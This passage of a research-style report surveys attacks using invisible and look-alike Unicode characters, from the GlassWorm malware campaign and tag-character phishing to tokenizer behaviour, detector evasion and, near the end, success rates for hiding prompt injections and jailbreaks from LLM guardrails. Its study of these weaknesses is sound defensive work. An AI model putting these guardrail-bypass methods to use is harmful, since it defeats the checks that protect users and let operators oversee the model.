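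This method hides less than Trojan Source because the decoding lines remain visible. A reviewer who noticed them would have reason for suspicion, since legitimate programs rarely run the contents of a string that looks empty. Software can also easily detect long runs of variation selectors, because ordinary text needs at most one after a visible character.

The security company Aikido first found the technique in March 2025, in malicious packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. In *Glassworm Is Back*, Aikido's researcher Makari (2026) refers to private-use characters, a different class, but the code he describes uses the variation selector ranges. The attackers became widely known in October 2025, when they turned to Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors. Truesec's *GlassWorm* reports that they compromised seven extensions on 17 October, which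 had 35,800 downloads in total, and that ten extensions were distributing the malware two days later.

Once installed, the malware stole passwords and access tokens for npm, GitHub and Git, emptied cryptocurrency wallets and let the attackers route their traffic through the victim's computer. Researchers called it a worm because it used the stolen tokens to insert itself into more packages and extensions. It found its control servers by reading messages the attackers had left on the Solana blockchain, a public record that nobody can delete.

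The attackers changed their approach several times. By the end of October 2025 they were altering repositories on GitHub. On 30 January 2026 they used a real developer's account to poison four established extensions with more than 22,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Supply Chain Attack Used Compromised Dev Account to Spread GlassWorm* (2026). Open VSX has since removed the malicious versions.

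A larger wave followed in March. Makari searched GitHub for the decoding lines and found at least 151 repositories, most of them apparently compromised between 3 and 9 March. Owners had already deleted many other affected repositories. The attackers surrounded the hidden code with plausible small changes, such as documentation fixes or a new version number. Makari suspects they used AI to write these changes, since each one suited the style of its project.

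At the same time, other companies were reporting what seemed to be separate attacks. OpenSourceMalware decoded some of the hidden programs and found that they used the same Solana address and some of the same servers as the other attacks. Together, the reports covered at least 433 repositories, packages and extensions, not all of which contained invisible characters.

| Where | Number affected | How the attackers hid the code |
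|---|---|---|
| JavaScript repositories on GitHub | at least 151 | variation selectors |
| Python repositories on GitHub | at least 200 | compression and encryption |
| Open VSX extensions | 72 | variation selectors in the one that OpenSourceMalware examined |
| npm packages | at least 10 | variation selectors |

The 72 extensions also spread in a new way. The Hacker News' *GlassWorm Supply-Chain Attack Abuses 72 Open VSX Extensions to Target Developers* (2026) explains that an attacker could publish a harmless extension, wait until people trusted it and then issue an update that required a malicious extension, which the editor installed automatically. A reviewer who examined the first extension would have found no malicious code in it, visible or invisible.

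In April researchers found another 73 extensions that copied popular ones. Six were malicious and the rest were apparently dormant. The Hacker News (2026) put the total since 21 December at more than 320 items. SC Media reports that the malicious extensions used the same trick with requirements, along with compiled programs and scrambled JavaScript, and that Open VSX no longer offered any of the 73 by the time of its report. Invisible characters were by then only one of several ways to hide the malicious code, so a scanner that looked only for variation selectors would have missed much of the campaign.

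On 26 May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut off all four channels through which the attackers controlled infected machines: the blockchain, a file-sharing network, event titles in Google Calendar and ordinary servers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports more than 300 poisoned GitHub repositories and says that infected machines can no longer receive instructions. But the stolen passwords remained useful to whoever held them, and extensions linked to the campaign kept appearing. In October, Boychenko's *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (2026) reported two malicious colour themes for VS Code, with thousands of installations across Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX.

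## What tokenizers do with unusual characters

A language model receives only token numbers and looks up a list of values, learned in training, for each one. An altered character therefore affects the model only by changing the sequence of tokens. The size of the change depends on which pieces of text are in the tokenizer's vocabulary and how the tokenizer handles text that matches none of them.

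### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

Most language models use subword tokenization, which gives common words their own tokens and builds rare words from fragments. This handles new names and misspellings that a whole-word vocabulary would have no entry for, and it avoids the very long sequences that single-letter tokens would produce. To find the fragments, byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

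Suppose the training text consists of "pay" five times, "pal" three times and "say" twice. The pair p and a occurs eight times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "pa". "pa" comes before y five times and before l three times, so the next two merges create "pay" and "pal". The tokenizer applies these merges to new text in the same order, so it splits "paypal" into the tokens "pay" and "pal".

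WordPiece, used in Google's BERT models, also merges pairs, but it picks the merge that makes the training text most probable. In both methods, what becomes a token depends largely on frequency. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have a token for the typo "teh" than one built from edited text.

Before merging, most tokenizers also split text at spaces and often wherever letters meet digits or punctuation. No token can cross these splits, so "New York" is always at least two tokens in these systems, however often it occurs.

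### One altered word in three designs

An attacker could replace the first a of "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, or insert a zero-width space after it. In UTF-8 the Cyrillic letter has the bytes D0 B0 and the zero-width space has E2 80 8B. The table shows how three kinds of tokenizer would encode each version if their training text contained neither character. The first two use the small vocabulary from the example above.

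| Design | "paypal" | With Cyrillic а | With zero-width space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the text first, then uses an unknown token | pay, pal | unknown | pay, pal |
| Falls back to single bytes | pay, pal | p, D0, B0, y, pal | pa, E2, 80, 8B, y, pal |
| Uses single bytes throughout | 70, 61, 79, 70, 61, 6C | 70, D0, B0, 79, 70, 61, 6C | 70, 61, E2, 80, 8B, 79, 70, 61, 6C |

The first design resembles that of mBERT, Google's multilingual version of BERT. Its tokenizer removes or converts zero-width characters. If it cannot build a word from the pieces in its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with a placeholder, which marks the word's position but doesn't identify it. This can happen to correctly spelled words too. Altıntaş and colleagues report that mBERT's tokenizer turns the Turkish word *ineğin* ("the cow's") into an unknown token but splits the misspelling *inekin* into two known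 pieces.

Byte fallback avoids unknown tokens by reserving 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. Firestone and colleagues illustrate it with how Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer handles an Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed". The word contains a letter, U+A66E, that occurs in only one manuscript, from the 15th century. The tokenizer encodes that letter as three single-byte tokens and splits the rest of the word into ordinary Cyrillic pieces.

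ByT5, another Google model, represents all text as bytes. Its vocabulary has only 259 entries, and changing a letter affects only the tokens for that letter. The drawback is that it produces longer sequences. In sample sentences from five languages, ByT5 averaged 5.79 tokens per word, compared with 1.54 for mBERT.

Many current models use a compromise called byte-level BPE, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent byte pairs. OpenAI has used it since GPT-2, and Qwen and Llama 3 also use it. If the training text includes enough Russian, the tokenizer will merge D0 and B0, the two bytes of the Cyrillic а, and the altered "paypal" becomes p, а, y, pal. Altıntaş and colleagues count byte-level BPE as a form of byte fallback because neither needs an unknown token. Firestone and colleagues separate the two because a byte-level tokenizer can also learn tokens that contain only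 part of a character. For example, curly quotation marks, dashes and the zero-width space all begin with E2 80, so those two bytes are likely candidates for a merge.

### Why one character breaks up a familiar word

In the second row of the table, neither altered version contains the token "pay". The model cannot use what it learned about that token and has to infer the word from a letter or two and some bytes that rarely appear inside English words. An invisible character can have this effect even if it has its own token. If a tokenizer splits text wherever letters meet other characters, it does so before merging starts, so it cannot merge the two parts of the word.

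Ordinary typing errors also break up words, though usually into more familiar pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) suggests that look-alike characters confused a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text in the same way, by turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are plausible, but RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, so it can represent any look-alike without an unknown token.

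The way a tokenizer splits a prompt can also affect how well a model's safety training works. Earlier researchers found that some unusual splits of the same text got past a model's refusals. A company can prevent this by accepting only text from its users and doing the tokenizing itself. Firestone and colleagues point out that look-alike characters might get around this defense, because they force a different split even when the user submits only text.

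### Classifiers that ignore invisible characters

Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 widely used tokenizers. Two of them, those of mBERT and Meta's multilingual model XGLM, remove zero-width characters or convert them to something more ordinary. If a classifier's tokenizer deletes a character, the classifier receives the same tokens with or without it, so breaking up a forbidden word with that character doesn't change the score.

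The classifier also cannot detect that the deleted characters were there. This is a weakness in a guardrail if the tokenizer of the model behind it keeps them, because any text written in those characters would reach the model without being checked. The model may or may not be able to interpret such text.

Ten of the 14 tokenizers apply no Unicode normalization. The Qwen 3 and Cohere Aya tokenizers apply NFC, and one other applies NFD. Only XGLM's applies NFKC, which also converts fullwidth and mathematical letters to ordinary ones, so XGLM cannot reproduce the original letters in its output.

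### How many tokens a variation selector takes

Variation selectors are invisible, but they can add many tokens to a model's input. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how many tokens each of the 256 selectors becomes in six tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | One token | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 92.2% |
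| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 0.4% | 0% | 5.9% | 93.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0% | 5.5% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.3% | 2.7% | 91.0% | 0% |

The figures for Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral follow from UTF-8, because their tokenizers have no entry for most of these rare selectors and use one token per byte. The 240 selectors in the larger block, 93.75% of the 256, take four bytes and therefore four tokens each. The other 16 take three bytes, and nearly all of them take three tokens. The exception in Llama 2 and Vicuna is probably U+FE0F, which is common in emoji.

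By this count, a hundred selectors from the larger block add 400 tokens to a prompt for GPT-4 and about 300 for Llama 3.1, without changing the text on the screen. Gao and colleagues also used variation selectors to weaken the refusals of four older open models.

### When the text no longer fits

Many classifiers process only a fixed number of tokens and ignore the rest, so an alteration that breaks words into small pieces can push most of a document past the limit. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) reports this effect in tests of detectors of machine-written text. The tests used RAID, a public collection that contains altered copies of each machine-written text, with 5,149 texts in each version. They scored at most 512 tokens per text, counted with the Falcon model's tokenizer.

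| Version | Texts cut off at 512 tokens | Typical change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 87.3% | 96.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | 99.4% | 98.4% |

The last column gives the median change in tokens. The change for each text is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original tokens into the altered ones, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The median was only 61.3% when a program paraphrased the texts instead, so alterations that left a text looking the same to a person typically changed its tokens more than rewording it throughout did.

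The zero-width version has invisible characters between the letters, so the tokenizer splits almost every word. If each letter and each zero-width space takes one token, the detector's 512-token limit covers about 256 visible characters, or roughly 45 English words. The detector then classifies a whole article from its first few sentences. A moderation filter with the same limit would miss any abuse after that point.

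A filter can avoid truncation by processing a long text in overlapping sections, but every invisible character then adds to its processing time, which helps an attacker who wants to slow it down. Large language models accept far longer inputs, so truncation is less of a risk for them. The extra tokens still raise the cost, because providers usually charge by the token.

### Invalid text in a model's output

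Tokenizers also turn a model's output tokens back into text by joining their bytes and decoding the result. Firestone and colleagues proved that a model can produce ill-formed UTF-8 if its vocabulary contains any token that is ill-formed UTF-8.

Let *V* be the vocabulary, *V*\* the set of all finite sequences of its tokens, and *U*\* the set of all well-formed UTF-8 strings. If *V* ⊄ *U*\*, then *V*\* ⊄ *U*\*, because a sequence containing only an ill-formed token *t* is an ill-formed output.

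The theorem applies to byte fallback as well as byte-level BPE, because any single byte from 0x80 upwards is ill-formed alone. A developer could avoid the problem by allowing only tokens made of whole characters, but the vocabulary would then need thousands of basic entries to cover the world's scripts, and any character it left out would become an unknown token. The theorem shows only that a vocabulary with such bytes permits invalid text, not how often a model produces it.

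A second result causes more everyday trouble because it also affects valid output. Decoding two pieces separately and joining the results can give different text from joining the bytes first, so decode(*a*) + decode(*b*) does not always equal decode(*a* + *b*). For example, the Sanskrit letter अ has the bytes E0 A4 85, and one of OpenAI's tokenizers splits it into E0 A4 and 85. The two tokens decode to the letter together, but neither is valid alone, so the user sees replacement characters if they are decoded one at a time.

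Chat programs run into this because they display an answer while the model is still generating it. Users of Hugging Face's text-generation server reported missing and garbled characters, and three similar programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, had the same fault. Their developers changed the software to decode the latest tokens again each time a new one arrives and to release text only when it ends in a complete character. This fixes the display of a single answer, but it doesn't help if a program decodes two fragments separately, stores them as text and joins them later, because the original bytes are already lost. A guardrail that checks an answer as it arrives needs the same precaution, or it may check replacement characters where the user will see letters.

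Software that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, such as a programming language's, is also vulnerable. At each step it blocks every token that would break the rules. The mathematical sign ∀ may be split into two tokens, one for the bytes E2 88 and one for the byte 80, so the software has to allow the first token before it forms a complete character. Firestone and colleagues found that two such tools, Synchromesh and SynCode, had problems with grammars that contained emoji or mathematical symbols, because both checked characters instead of bytes. In a test that asked for a single emoji in response to a tweet, SynCode 0.2.0 crashed on all 100 examples. The researchers fixed this in version 0.3.0, which had no crashes and produced the right emoji 62% of the time. Their paper describes no fix for Synchromesh.

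Silently dropping the invalid bytes is as risky here as in any other decoder. Firestone and colleagues consider it especially dangerous when a program then runs code that a model has written.

### What altered characters do to answers

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* that models can often answer a heavily altered question, even though one character can break up a word. They wanted to help teachers write homework that students could not just paste into a chatbot. They first replaced letters with look-alikes in a textbook question asking whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is always irrational. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered correctly when nearly every character had been changed and a person would have struggled to read the question.

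The researchers attribute this to the models having been trained on the question many times, which let them fill in what was missing. When the researchers deleted "rational" from "nonzero rational number", the models put it back without comment. Restoring the word was a mistake because the altered question has a different answer. The product of two irrational numbers can be rational, as in √2 × √2 = 2.

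The researchers then exploited this tendency by slightly changing familiar questions and writing the new digit as a look-alike character that the models did not recognize. When a question asked about 7*x* instead of *x*, ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved the textbook version. In a well-known puzzle about measuring water with an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini still used 8 gallons.

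They tried this on 69 text-only problems from a discrete mathematics course and report that they could make both systems fail on all of them.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed, on average | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Most attempts needed | 5 | 12 |
| Characters altered, on average | 3.09 | 3.01 |

Altering more characters was not always more effective. In a question about the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, the researchers replaced four of the 1s with a look-alike of 7. ChatGPT read the character as π, treated it as a common factor and solved the problem by the right method with the wrong symbol. When only one 1 was replaced, ChatGPT treated the look-alike as a 1 and solved the textbook problem. Its response also included a note that some symbols had not displayed properly, which would have alerted an attentive student.

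The study shows that look-alikes can mislead a strong model, but not how often they do so on their own. The researchers also reworded many of the questions, and they did not measure how often the models failed on the reworded questions in plain characters. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, so at least one failure apparently needed no look-alike. The researchers stopped once an attempt had worked, so a chance error would count as a success. They do not name the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

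Altıntaş and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design and data source but different tokenizers. They then asked the models 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France, in five languages and with various alterations. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

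| Tokenizer | Look-alikes, English | Zero-width, Persian | Zero-width, Chinese | Styled letters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 8% | 9% | 0% | 61% |
| XGLM | 3% | 19% | 3% | 11% |
| ByT5 | 6% | 32% | −11% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 23% | −3% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 | 12% | 30% | 3% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 | 11% | 38% | 11% | 57% |
| Aya | 28% | 23% | −14% | 58% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 24% | −1% | 53% |

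Styled letters, such as letters in circles, did by far the most damage. XGLM lost much less accuracy than the others because NFKC had already turned most of these into plain letters. Zero-width characters had little effect in Chinese but lowered accuracy in Persian, which needs some of them for correct spelling. Even mBERT and XGLM did worse there, perhaps because their tokenizers turn some of these characters into spaces. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 40 questions, one more wrong answer lowers accuracy by about 3%. It is also hard to see why invisible characters would really improve a model's Chinese.

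Larger models were not much better in this test. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, and the average loss across all types of alteration was 26% for the models with 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% for the one with seven billion. Commercial-scale models with far more training showed only modest improvements. The researchers conclude that the tokenizer matters more than model size. That may hold for their short multiple-choice questions, but ChatGPT's success with the nearly unreadable textbook problem suggests that a strong model can recover much of an altered text when the context provides enough clues.

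*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tests Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with three to nine billion parameters on ordinary questions split into single characters, without any extra training. The models can stay fairly accurate on such input, which the paper attributes to their reassembling the words internally. However, the letters in these tests were all correct. A look-alike character both breaks up the word and removes one of the letters the model would need to rebuild it.

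Developers can also train a model on the same text split into tokens in different ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that this makes models substantially more robust to attacks on tokenization. The training does not change the tokenizer, so characters that the tokenizer deletes or replaces with an unknown token are still lost.

Tests that name more recent commercial models are only starting to appear. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) covers GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it only tests whether they can moderate Chinese text with altered characters and doesn't check whether they can still answer questions correctly.

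## How filters, classifiers and search engines fail on altered text

Many email filters still search messages for particular words, and an exact search fails if one extra code point separates the letters. Spammers have long used zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and look-alike characters to evade these searches. *Phishing Attack Uses Invisible Characters in Email Subject Lines to Bypass Filters* (Apostol, 2025) describes a message about an expiring password with soft hyphens scattered through its subject line. A few months later, a much larger phishing campaign used tag characters the same way.

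### A campaign that split the word "funding"

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers searched email for tag characters, expecting hidden instructions to AI assistants, and instead found them being used to evade phishing detection. At first the search kept flagging harmless messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. After the team excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems and from researchers testing the technique. Matches then rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day.

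The new messages offered business loans and lines of credit. The attackers inserted U+E0020, the tag version of a space, inside words such as "funding". The recipient still read "funding", but a filter received "fun", a tag character and "ding". In the messages Microsoft examined, the tag characters spelled out no hidden text.

In the first weeks the campaign sent between 1 and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. Volume had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February. The dates need not conflict, because the earlier one comes from a chart that ends about a week after the surge began.

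The attackers sent the messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation makes its mail harder to block. They used 148 finance-themed sender domains on the first day. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies such messages the same way with or without the invisible characters.

According to Microsoft (2026), protections that did not depend on spotting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. They included checks on the reputation of senders and links, trained classifiers, and a tool that reads the text from an image of the message. TNW concludes that the evasion failed.

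That seems right for Microsoft's customers, but the figure doesn't show that the tag characters had no effect. Microsoft gives no detection rate for the same messages without them, and other companies' filters may have fewer layers. Microsoft also doesn't say how many of the remaining messages reached an inbox. On the busiest day, 1% would have been about 24,000 messages. The wider campaign began before the attackers adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them, so it did not depend on them.

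Kochavi and Wolstencroft suggest that the attackers' main target was probably trained classifiers rather than keyword lists, since splitting a word produces unfamiliar tokens. Their data cannot test this, and neither can the data in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), which tried language models as phishing filters. Only five emails in its sample contained unusual characters, all caused by encoding errors in old mail systems. The models were right in 42 of 45 predictions on these emails, but stray accented letters are much easier to handle than deliberately disguised text.

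### The Bad Characters experiments

The four classes of imperceptible change come from *Bad Characters*, which also reports the first broad experiments on them. Boucher and his colleagues ran these in 2021 and 2022, testing eight models on five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and classifying emotions. Five of the models were open, and three were commercial services from Google and Microsoft.

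Each text received between zero and five changes. Each change inserted an invisible character, replaced a letter with a look-alike, used bidirectional controls to swap two characters, or added a letter and a backspace. An automated black-box search chose the changes using only the model's output. The search took an average of 18 seconds for a toxic comment and about seven minutes for a sentence in the translation task.

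| Task and model | Texts | Largest effect | Did invisible characters work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, IBM | 250 | detection fell by up to 75% | no |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, Facebook's RoBERTa | 100 | 80.0% received the attacker's chosen label | yes |
| Names in text, BERT | 500 | 90.2% received the chosen label | no |
| Emotions, DistilBERT | 500 | 79.2% received the chosen label | no |

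The last three percentages are attack success rates, and they are less impressive when compared with the rates the attacker would get on unaltered text. In the second task, the researchers targeted each of the three possible labels in turn. One of these was the correct answer, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any change to the text. With six emotions, the share would be about a sixth.

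The 90.2% figure is harder to interpret because some sentences could have counted as successes without being altered. An attempt to produce the label "person", for instance, succeeded if the model gave that label to at least one token, which could happen with any sentence that named a person.

In the second task, the attack's success rate fell only from 80.0% to 79.6% when the search used the model's chosen label without its confidence score. Hiding confidence scores from customers would therefore not have protected this model much.

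Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models. Boucher thinks the most likely reason is that their tokenizers ignored the characters, as the related mBERT tokenizer does. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions worked on every model.

To limit costs, the tests of commercial services used smaller samples of 20 sentences for each translation service and 50 comments for Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. Alterations chosen to confuse Google Translate also worsened Microsoft's translations, and vice versa. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare a text on one service and use it against another.

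The team also compared their method with five earlier ones that misspell words or replace them with synonyms. With ten changes, the imperceptible alterations fooled Facebook's RoBERTa model about as often as the visible ones did.

A separate experiment used the search to find alterations that slowed Facebook's translation model as much as possible. Reorderings slowed it the most, but the comparison slightly favors them because each reordering inserts several control characters and counts as a single change. Earlier researchers had achieved larger slowdowns by putting Chinese characters into Russian text, a change any reader would notice.

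### Hiding pages and planting results

To test search engines, Boucher and his colleagues put altered copies of Simple English Wikipedia online. For Google and Bing, they used 100 articles, each in one unaltered and seven altered versions. They had difficulty getting the engines to list the pages, and after a year Google still had not listed them all. They could load the whole encyclopedia, about 224,000 articles, into Elasticsearch because it is open-source search software that companies run themselves.

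Two scores measure how well altered text manipulates search results. The hiding score is the share of altered pages that did not appear on the first page of results for an ordinary query. The surfacing score is the share of altered queries that brought up the page with the same alteration. An attacker who wants to show victims a planted page but keep it out of everyone else's results needs both scores to be high.

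| Alteration | Google: hiding | Google: surfacing | Bing: hiding | Bing: surfacing | Elasticsearch: hiding | Elasticsearch: surfacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| Look-alikes | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 99% |
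| Right-to-left override | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Letter and backspace | 100% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| Letter and delete character | 96% | 18% | 71% | 57% | 100% | 99% |

Google ignored the joiner and the non-joiner, so neither could hide a page. It also seems to have treated pages containing these characters as duplicates of the unaltered ones and shown only one of them, which would explain why even an ordinary query found the unaltered page only 39% of the time. Look-alikes and overrides got past Google almost every time. Bing had no apparent defence against any of the alterations. The backspace and delete characters are less useful to an attacker than the table suggests, because most browsers show traces of them.

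Google may treat the zero-width space as a word break, which is its role in Thai and Khmer. It would then split an English word with a zero-width space after every letter into single letters.

This could also explain Elasticsearch's surfacing score of 0%, since single letters would match thousands of articles. Boucher instead infers that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries. But in another test, where the titles contained varying numbers of zero-width spaces, altered queries found the right page 99% of the time. That result is hard to reconcile with Boucher's explanation.

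The researchers then searched the ordinary web with 100 yes-or-no questions, adding up to nine alterations at random positions. They measured how many of the original results disappeared. If *S*(*x*) is the set of results for a question *x*, and *x*′ is the altered question, the disruption score is

*M* = 1 − |*S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*x*′)| / |*S*(*x*)|.

A score of 0 means all the original results are still there, and 1 means none are. With nine alterations, overrides raised the score by 99 percentage points on Google and 98 on Bing. Look-alikes raised it by 77 points on Google and 88 on Bing. The joiner raised it by only 2 points on Google but 86 on Bing. The altered questions often led to pages with damaged text, such as documents with a space or hyphen between every letter.

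Chatbots that search the web had the same weakness. The researchers gave original and altered article titles to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard and compared the web pages they cited. Overrides and look-alikes changed nearly all the citations, raising the disruption score by at least 93 points. The other alterations raised it by 18 to 40 points.

These results date from 2023 or earlier, and it is unclear whether Google, Microsoft or Elasticsearch's developers have since changed how their products handle altered text.

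### Detectors of machine-written text

Schools, publishers and employers use detectors to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Someone passing off machine-written text as their own can try to fool these detectors by replacing characters with look-alikes. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tests this against a RoBERTa-based detector that had correctly identified all the machine-written samples before they were altered.

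| Characters replaced | Average number of replacements | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 15% | 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
| 30% | 89 | 59% |

Replacing more than about 15% of the characters hardly helped further. Rewriting the texts was much less effective than replacing characters. The detector still caught 95% of the texts after a language model had rewritten them three times to sound more human.

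The starting point of 100% overstates this detector's accuracy, because it also labelled 76.3% of the abstracts of human-written scientific papers as machine-written. With a threshold high enough to clear all of those abstracts, it caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts. The experiment shows that look-alike characters can change how a detector classifies a text, but this detector was already unreliable on formal prose.

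Alterations affect other detectors to very different degrees. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which they reduced the performance of the commercial detector GPTZero by 0.3% and that of the others by an average of 40.6%.

### When human text is altered too

Most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human ones, so a detector can do well just by reacting to the alteration. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both kinds of text and tested nine detectors on two public collections.

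They used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The usual test compares unaltered human texts with altered machine-written ones, while the two-sided test compares altered versions of both.

The table shows results for zero-width characters. For the last column, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

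| Detector | Nothing altered | Only machine text altered | Both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 99.9% |

Two of these detectors flag almost everything that contains zero-width characters, so they seem nearly perfect by the usual test. The log-likelihood detector measures how easily a language model can predict the text, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. An invisible character after every letter creates a very regular pattern, which probably makes human writing look predictable too.

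A trained classifier based on RoBERTa made the opposite error, rating nearly all machine text as more human than the human writing when only the machine text contained zero-width characters. Its AUROC fell from 0.72 to about 0.02, and it caught none of the altered texts at the 1% threshold.

The effect of look-alikes also depended on the detector's underlying model. They raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.23 when it used GPT-2 and lowered it by 0.30 when it used GPT-Neo. Across both collections and all types of alteration, including paraphrasing, detection seemed to improve in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration. None of the 39 showed a statistically significant gain once the researchers altered the human-written texts too.

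Writers rarely put an invisible character after every letter by accident, so honest authors are unlikely to be falsely accused at rates close to these. But someone could frame an author by altering a copy of their work before submitting it to a detector. The test did not measure how many stray characters, perhaps copied from a web page, would be enough to cause a false accusation.

Training on suitable data seems to help. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages. It pooled four kinds of alteration: zero-width characters and inserted, replaced or deleted letters. Its main measure was the F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector.

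| Detector | Ordinary texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 66.9% | 26.8% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 45.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 99.95% | 97.9% |
| mDeBERTa classifier | 99.96% | 98.3% |

The two classifiers at the bottom were trained on the benchmark's own training texts, and their performance barely dropped, unlike that of the RoBERTa classifier in the two-sided study. Different tokenizers may also have contributed to this gap, because RoBERTa's preserves zero-width characters as bytes. The pooled scores do not show how each classifier would perform on zero-width characters alone.

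### Six guardrails and twelve alterations

A guardrail also classifies text, but the text it allows goes on to a language model. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guardrails designed to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The researchers altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in 12 ways and counted how often each guardrail labelled the altered text benign.

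They call this share the attack success rate. It includes prompts that the guardrail would have missed anyway, so the table also shows the share it missed without alteration. The figures for altered prompts are averages over the 12 alterations.

| Guardrail | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
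| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 10.3% | 60.2% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 0% | 73.1% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 12.8% | 72.5% |

Azure, Protect AI v1 and Meta miss altered injections at similar rates, but for different reasons. Meta's guardrail caught nearly every unaltered injection but missed most of them once the characters changed. Protect AI v1 missed 61.7% of the injections in plain text, and altering them raised that rate by less than 16 percentage points.

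Hiding the whole prompt in variation selectors worked every time against every guardrail. If the 12 alterations count equally in the average for Protect AI v2, the other 11 must have succeeded against it only 13% of the time, less often than the unaltered prompts. Most alterations apparently made this guardrail slightly more likely to flag a prompt. Only variation selectors and tag characters got past it on a large scale.

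The alterations themselves also differed widely, as these averages across the guardrails show.

| Alteration | Injections labelled benign | Jailbreaks labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hidden in variation selectors | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt hidden in tag characters | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Letters replaced with digits | 81.2% | 94.6% |
| Text reversed from right to left | 78.7% | 99.2% |
| Upside-down letters | 63.5% | 100% |
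| Letters removed at random | 26.8% | 8.0% |

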